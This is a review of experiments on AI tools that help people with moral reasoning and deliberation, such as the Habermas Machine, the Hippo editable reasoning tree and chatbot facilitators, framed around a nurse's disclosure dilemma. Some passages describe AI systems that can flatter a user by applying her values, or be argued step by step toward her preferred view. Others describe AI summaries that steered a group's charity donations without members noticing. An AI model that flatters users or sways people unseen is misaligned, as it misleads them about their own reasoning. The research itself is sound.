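In MIT Media Lab's *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking*, people who saw questions were better at spotting flawed statements than people who saw explanations, even though following the explanations would have given them the right answer every time. Those who saw questions also wanted more information before making up their minds. This is encouraging for the scrutiny hypothesis, but the questions may have helped partly by making people suspicious of all arguments, including sound ones.

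The subject matter was close to ethics, but the task had correct answers, since a statement about immigration can be illogical whatever one thinks of immigration. The AI was also always right, so its questions always pointed to a real issue. A mistaken chatbot could ask the nurse whether the hospital's policy really requires disclosure when it plainly does, and lead her to look for problems that don't exist.

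Not every question is meant to make people reason. *Is That Clear?* (2026) separates questions that probe an answer from clarifying questions, which an AI asks to find out what the user wants before it replies. A clarifying question such as "Would you like advice on what to say?" is useful to the nurse but does not advance her reasoning.

The philosophers' Socratic assistant would do much more than add one question to a statement, and there are few good tests of it. *The Art of Midwifery in LLMs* (Wu, Wang and Liu, 2026) compared four personas for a moral assistant on six dilemmas, including whether to report fraud at work. The personas were a Socratic questioner, a comforting "guardian angel", a rational counsellor and a "virtue exemplar" that combined the other three approaches. The virtue exemplar performed best.

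But no one sought advice in this study. The researchers sent scripted messages to five language models and coders scored the 360 replies, so the results describe what models write, not how it affects readers. The ranking also depends on how the replies were scored. The Socratic persona had the highest average across the six scales, 5.95 out of 7 against the virtue exemplar's 5.64, but ranked below it because the final score penalised uneven results. On some scales, coders gave top marks for Socratic questions and for refusing to judge, which a Socratic persona does by design. Galatolo and colleagues' benchmark for moral assistants also tests models, not their users.

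*Reflecti-Mate* (2026) compared two assistants that asked people questions as they made decisions. Only one kept a profile of the user's thinking and adapted its questions to it. This comparison can show which assistant is better, but not whether asking questions is better than giving a verdict.

*When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing this on a moral question. In groups of three, 217 students discussed whether a driverless car should put its passengers first, protect pedestrians or treat all lives equally. In some groups, the third member was secretly a chatbot that either supported the others and looked for agreement, or questioned their ideas and raised alternatives.

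The supportive chatbot, rather than the sceptical one, led students to make more claims that gave a reason and acknowledged its limits, such as "protect pedestrians, because they didn't choose the risk, unless that means killing a whole family". The sceptical chatbot modestly widened the range of moral considerations. Students' final choices depended mainly on their initial positions, and their written justifications afterwards were only slightly more complex.

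The better arguments appeared while the chatbot was taking part, so students may have been imitating its way of talking. The groups with a chatbot also had two students instead of three, and those students thought the chatbot was a person. The nurse knows she is talking to a machine, so she might dismiss its objections more easily, or defer to them.

Nobody seems to have given some people a Socratic assistant and others a chatbot that offers verdicts and reasons, then tested both groups on new moral cases without the AI's help. For now, the case for asking questions rests mostly on Danry and colleagues' logic task.

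### Reasoning that people can edit

Someone who spots a mistake in a chatbot's reasoning usually has to explain it in a new message and hope the next reply reflects it. *Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents Hippo, an interface that lets people correct the reasoning directly. A language model splits the reasoning into short steps and arranges them as a tree, with broad topics branching into details. Users can add, rewrite, delete or regenerate steps, and the system then writes its answer from the edited version. Pointing at a sentence in the answer highlights the steps connected to it.

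For the nurse, one branch might deal with the family, another with her colleague and a third with hospital policy. In the family branch, she finds the chatbot's assumption that "the patient would want his family informed". She replaces it with "he has asked us to keep his care private", and the advice changes.

Hippo can also pause and prompt her for information it doesn't have. An early version paused for confirmation at every step, which took too much attention, so Pang and colleagues limited the pauses to steps that needed the user's context. This is cognitive forcing at the points where the user has knowledge the AI lacks, which seems a sensible use of her effort.

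The 16 participants in one study reported more control over the reasoning, more awareness of its assumptions and more confidence in their final decisions than with a simpler editable display. The tasks involved trade-offs rather than right answers, so they resemble the nurse's problem more than a science quiz does. But the study measured how people felt about their decisions, and bad advice also raises confidence.

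Editing could make motivated reasoning easier. If the nurse wants to protect her colleague, she can delete the branch about the family's trust and get a well-organised case for silence, built from steps she has approved. The chatbot that Giubilini and Savulescu imagined could flatter its user only by applying her values, whereas this one lets her remove any step that counts against the conclusion she wants. An interface could reduce this risk by showing the deleted steps beside the new verdict and asking her why she removed them.

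## What have experiments with AI-assisted deliberation found?

A nurse who edits a chatbot's reasoning alone can delete an inconvenient step unchallenged, but a colleague might object if the whole ward were discussing the question. Researchers have tested AI in several forms of deliberation, meaning an exchange of reasons before a decision. Most of the questions were about public policy, such as whether to lower the voting age, but like the nurse's question, they have no established correct answer.

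### How the Habermas Machine works

Google DeepMind researchers built a system that writes statements a divided group can endorse. They named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would agree if they deliberated under ideal conditions. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments that tested the system with 5,734 UK residents, usually in groups of five.

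Suppose five nurses use it to discuss whether staff should tell families about harmless dosing errors:

1. Each nurse privately writes a short opinion. One thinks families should always know. Another fears that staff will stop reporting mistakes if every harmless one reaches the relatives.
2. A language model turns the five opinions into 16 candidate group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each nurse would rank the 16, based on what she wrote.
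4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The system repeats steps 2 to 4 to produce several winners.
5. The nurses rank these statements themselves, and the same rule picks one.
6. Each nurse privately writes a critique of it.
7. The system uses the critiques to write revised statements, and the nurses rank those.
8. The nurses choose between the original winner and the revised one.

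This takes about 15 minutes per question. The nurses never talk to one another, and the system's only goal is to write something they will endorse.

To compare the system with people, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six and made one member of each the mediator. The mediators weren't professionals, but they received some training and a bonus for each statement the group preferred to the machine's. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. This comparison left out the critiques, so it tested only the first half of the procedure. Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative. Tessler and colleagues write in the paper's summary that the judges also found these statements fairer, but the detailed results show no significant difference in fairness.

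The critiques improved the statements, at least in participants' judgment. In a separate experiment, 245 people wrote critiques, but the system used them for only some of the revised statements. Participants ranked the statements that used their critiques higher than those revised without them.

### Better judgment or better wording?

Tessler and colleagues also measured whether groups became less divided. They subtracted the percentage of members on the minority side from the percentage on the majority side, so a four-to-one split scores 60 and a three-to-two split scores 20. In the three main experiments, with 1,692 people, the average score rose by about 8 points. In a group of five, one person joining the majority raises the score by 40 points, so the average rise is equivalent to one person doing so in about every fifth discussion.

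Another 372 people read and rated one another's opinions without any group statement, and their groups became no less divided. The machine's statements therefore seem to have reduced division in a way that reading other people's opinions did not. These participants also wrote no critiques, which might have affected the result. But groups with human mediators wrote none either, and they converged by a similar amount when they preferred the human's statement. This exploratory comparison suggests that an acceptable group statement can bring people together whether a person or a machine writes it.

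This could happen in at least two ways. A good statement might connect the nurses' concerns in a way none of them had thought of, for example by proposing to tell families about errors without naming the person responsible. Or it might be a well-written compromise that nobody minds signing. All five nurses could vote for "Families deserve honesty and staff deserve support", for example, even though it doesn't settle what the nurse should do.

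Participants' own reports fit either explanation. They said their view had moved closer to the group's in 30% of discussions and had not changed in 60%. Yet in two thirds of discussions, they said the final group statement expressed their current view better than their original opinion did. The original opinions averaged 65 words and the machine's statements about 126, so some people may have preferred the statement because it expressed their existing view more fully.

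A virtual citizens' assembly provides the strongest evidence that more than compromise was involved. Two hundred people, chosen to represent the UK population, discussed nine questions in three weekly sessions. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, and support for encouraging national pride rose from 42% to 57%, though the statistical evidence for the second shift was weaker. Both positions began with minority support, so people can't simply have been moving towards the majority view. Opinions on Brexit didn't change.

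These shifts could mean that one side had better arguments, or that the machine's statements favoured that side. Tessler and colleagues found no significant link between how far the statements leaned one way and how many people moved that way, but their estimate was too imprecise to rule out a link. The assembly also had no comparison group that deliberated without the machine.

Agreement would be a poor measure of judgment even without these problems. If all five nurses wrongly believed that hospital policy exempts harmless errors from disclosure, a statement that repeated the mistake could win unanimously. The developers acknowledge that ill-informed opinions can produce ill-informed statements. In a follow-up paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) say that the original design deliberately set aside the quality of people's opinions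 to focus on combining them fairly. They describe common ground as something people accept for the purposes of a discussion, which may include a clear account of where they still disagree.

Others object to aiming for agreement at all. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), the critic Volpe points out that Habermas himself didn't think deliberation should be organised around reaching consensus. Researchers could measure other outcomes instead, and *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) lists several existing measures, including gains in knowledge and the quality of people's arguments.

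### What happens to minority views?

A machine designed to win endorsement could please four nurses by ignoring the fifth. To check for this, Tessler and colleagues used software that places a text on a scale between the two sides of a question, then calculated how much weight each group statement gave to minority opinions. The minority made up 29% of participants on average, and its opinions received a weight of 29% in the initial statements and 36% in the revised ones. The developers therefore conclude that critiques let dissenters pull the text towards their side.

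People's opinions were less balanced than the text. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of discussions and the minority in 20% to 26%. A text can also be near the middle of the scale without including the minority's reasons. The outside judges found no significant difference between machine and human statements in whether they included the minority's view.

Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) object in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* that this protection exists only on average. The machine's voting rule, the Schulze method, lets a majority override everyone else. If six of ten nurses rank "always tell the family" first, it wins, however strongly the other four oppose it.

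They propose a rule that gives every group a veto in proportion to its size. If a group makes up a share *t* of the voters, it can block a statement when its members all prefer a share *s* of the possible statements to that one, and

*s* > 1 − *t*

Suppose three of ten nurses think no one should tell a family anything without the patient's consent. They can block "always tell the family" if there are more than 70 statements out of 100 that all three prefer to it. A group of seven would need only about 30. The rule protects small groups from the statements they like least but doesn't let them decide the result. Chooi and colleagues tested the rule on preferences generated by ChatGPT, so nobody yet knows how real groups would respond to it.

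Having an AI present one's views can also be uncomfortable. In *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026), 96 Koreans worked in groups of three senior members and one junior. In one version, an AI paraphrased opinions the junior had submitted privately. This raised participation, but juniors felt less safe and less satisfied, because the seniors dismissed the messages as coming from a machine and the juniors felt ignored. Juniors fared better when the AI posted its own counterarguments, which made disagreement seem more normal. A newly qualified nurse might find it easier to speak after a chatbot has disagreed with the ward manager.

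### Arguing with an AI that can change its mind

In *Towards Human-AI Deliberation*, Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tested deliberation between one person and an AI. Participants predicted whether a university had admitted applicants to a graduate programme. They first used sliders to show how much each fact about an applicant, such as their grades, counted for or against admission. The AI then showed its own ratings and pointed out where they differed from the participant's. Participants could argue with the AI about any of these differences, and either side could revise its ratings.

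A language model scored the strength of each argument, *s*, from 0 to 1. The system also estimated its own uncertainty, *u*, from 0 to 1. It then updated its rating with a weighted average:

new rating = [(1 − *u*) × AI's rating + *s* × person's rating] ÷ (1 − *u* + *s*)

Suppose the AI estimates that an applicant's grades raise her chances by 13 points, and the participant estimates that they lower them by 5. If *u* is 0.5, an argument that scores 0.5 moves the AI's estimate to +4, and a perfect argument moves it to +1. The AI's estimate can only stay the same or move towards the person's. Someone who kept making arguments that scored 0.5 would halve the disagreement each time, so a nurse looking for permission to keep quiet could eventually bring such a system close to her own view. Some participants thought the AI changed its view too easily, and 13 of the 48 who used it weren't sure why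 it had changed.

The study compared this system with a conventional one that gave a recommendation and showed how much each fact had contributed to it. A third group worked alone. The 153 participants each judged four difficult cases, and the AI was correct about half the time. The acceptance rates below are calculated from the paper's figures for overreliance and underreliance.

| | Conventional explanation | Deliberation |
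|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer when it was right | 71% | 68% |
| Accepted the AI's answer when it was wrong | 65% | 47% |
| Gap | 6 points | 21 points |
| Correct decisions | 52.4% | 59.8% |
| Median time per case | 33 seconds | 236 seconds |

Deliberation greatly reduced overreliance. Both groups made their own prediction before seeing the AI's, so that step can't explain the difference. But only the deliberation group rated every fact first, and committing to these more detailed judgments may have helped as much as the conversation did.

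It is less clear that people learned from the AI. Someone who ignored it and was right 60% of the time would agree with 60% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, a gap of 20 points. The deliberation group's results look much like that, and the group wasn't significantly more accurate than people working alone. Its members typically moved only 8.5% of the way towards the AI's estimate, compared with 54% in the other group. Deliberation may therefore have helped mainly by stopping people from following an inaccurate AI. With a more accurate one, the same resistance could make their decisions worse, and Ma and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to such systems.

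The conversations did expose a serious flaw in the AI, which had learned to favour American applicants over Asian ones. Of the 48 participants, 15 noticed this bias, and one asked why an applicant's country should matter at all. Participants trusted the deliberating AI less than others trusted the conventional one, which was reasonable given how often it was wrong. They were also less satisfied than people who worked alone.

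### Preparing people to argue with each other

An AI can also help people prepare for a discussion without taking part in it. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, had 1,173 Americans discuss a policy in groups of three. One of the three policies studied was police use of live facial recognition. Before the discussion, some participants spent seven minutes with a chatbot instructed to stay neutral, which asked what they thought, what they really knew and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions in writing, and a third set watched an unrelated video.

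The researchers then scored the quality of each group's discussion, partly on whether people justified their claims and respected counterarguments. A message such as "I'm against it" scored low. A high-scoring participant conceded that facial recognition had advantages, then argued that targeted searches with a warrant would achieve the same result without constant surveillance.

Groups that had talked to the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than those that had watched the video and 0.27 higher than those that had answered in writing. About 62% of the chatbot groups did better than the typical video group. The written questions alone made no detectable difference to the discussion and left people with slightly more extreme views than the video did. The chatbot's replies seem to have mattered, perhaps because it is harder to give a lazy answer when a follow-up question is coming.

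This experiment comes closer than the others to measuring people's own reasoning, because participants argued without the AI. However, the language model that coached them also scored their messages, and its scores may have favoured the way of talking it had encouraged. The researchers compared its scores with another model's and with human judgments of 108 messages, and found good agreement.

Before the discussion, people who had used the chatbot also said they understood their opponents' reasons better, but this advantage had mostly faded by the end. The groups that hadn't used it may have caught up by hearing those reasons from the opponents themselves. Similarly, 30% of chatbot users changed their rating of the policy during the preparation, compared with 17% of those who watched the video, but by the end of the discussion, opinions in all three conditions had shifted by about the same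 amount.

### When the AI joins the group

In other experiments, the AI takes part in the discussion itself. For *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025) had groups of four or five people discuss for ten minutes whether healthcare should use AI. Three times, a bot compared the conversation with a list of arguments drawn from a survey of 66 experts, looked for one nobody had made, and posted a question such as "Have you considered reliability?"

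In the first experiment, which had 1,786 participants, groups with the bot covered an average of 16.2 different arguments, compared with 14.7 without it. In the second, which had 2,611 participants, the average with the bot ranged from 16.2 to 17.4 across the different labels the researchers gave it, compared with 15.4 without it. Calling the bot an AI made no detectable difference.

This could help people notice omissions, which readers of a flawed moral argument often miss. On the nurse's ward, the bot might ask whether anyone has considered what the patient wants. But the count includes arguments that participants took up from the bot, so it doesn't show that they thought of more reasons themselves. The bot also didn't make participation more equal. In the second experiment, participants felt they had less opportunity to contribute and that the discussion represented people's views less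 well.

In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) asked groups to decide how to divide $7,200 among nine charities, a question with a moral side and real consequences. In the larger of two experiments, 675 people in groups of three discussed the split with no AI, with an AI that summarised the conversation, or with an AI that stepped in when, for example, people agreed without giving reasons.

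Neither AI significantly increased agreement. Groups agreed closely without help, leaving little room for improvement, and they had been promised more influence over the donations if they agreed. Participants still preferred having an AI, often because they felt it made sure everyone was heard, but their shares of the conversation were no more equal with it, and they took slightly fewer turns.

The AIs also seem to have changed where the money went. Groups gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less with one AI and 3.8 points less with the other. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis, so the result needs to be replicated. Based on the transcripts, they suspect the AIs made unusual proposals more prominent by repeating them. A summary can therefore influence a group even if it contains no recommendation, and members may not notice.

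People's reports about their own opinions can mislead too. In *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026), people who explored a display of others' views on a policy reported learning from it and changing their own position slightly, but their ratings before and after showed no change in support.

### What do these settings add to a displayed rationale?

Someone who reads a chatbot's rationale can accept it without having formed a view, hearing from anyone else or changing a word. The experiments differ in which of these they alter:

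| Setting | What people commit to first | Who answers them | What they can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habermas Machine | A written opinion | Nobody directly | The group statement, through critiques and votes |
| Ma and colleagues | A rating of every fact | The AI | The AI's ratings, through argument |
| Li and colleagues | A position on the policy | The AI, then other people | Nothing the AI wrote, because it only asks questions |
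| Parisi and colleagues | A division of the money | Other people and sometimes the AI | The group's division, through discussion |

Committing to a view first doesn't seem to be enough. In Ma and colleagues' study, the conventional group did this and still accepted most of the AI's wrong answers. In Li and colleagues' study, writers set out their views but didn't argue any better afterwards.

Disagreement from other people may matter more. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the chatbot improved discussions in groups whose members began on opposite sides, but made no detectable difference in groups without opposing members. There were only 88 groups of the second kind, which may have been too few to detect a small benefit. Colleagues can also contribute facts that no chatbot has, such as something the patient told the night staff.

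People who can contest a text have a reason to look for faults in it, and a group is more likely to find one than a single reader. In the experiment with planted flaws, only about 28% of readers noticed a missing step. If five nurses read the statement separately, each with that chance of noticing the gap, the probability that at least one would notice it is 1 − 0.72⁵, or about 81%. The real figure is probably lower, because nurses with the same training tend to overlook the same things. Private critiques at least prevent four nurses who miss the gap from persuading the fifth that nothing is wrong. But if only one nurse notices it, her correction will survive only if the system includes it in a revised statement and her colleagues vote for that statement.
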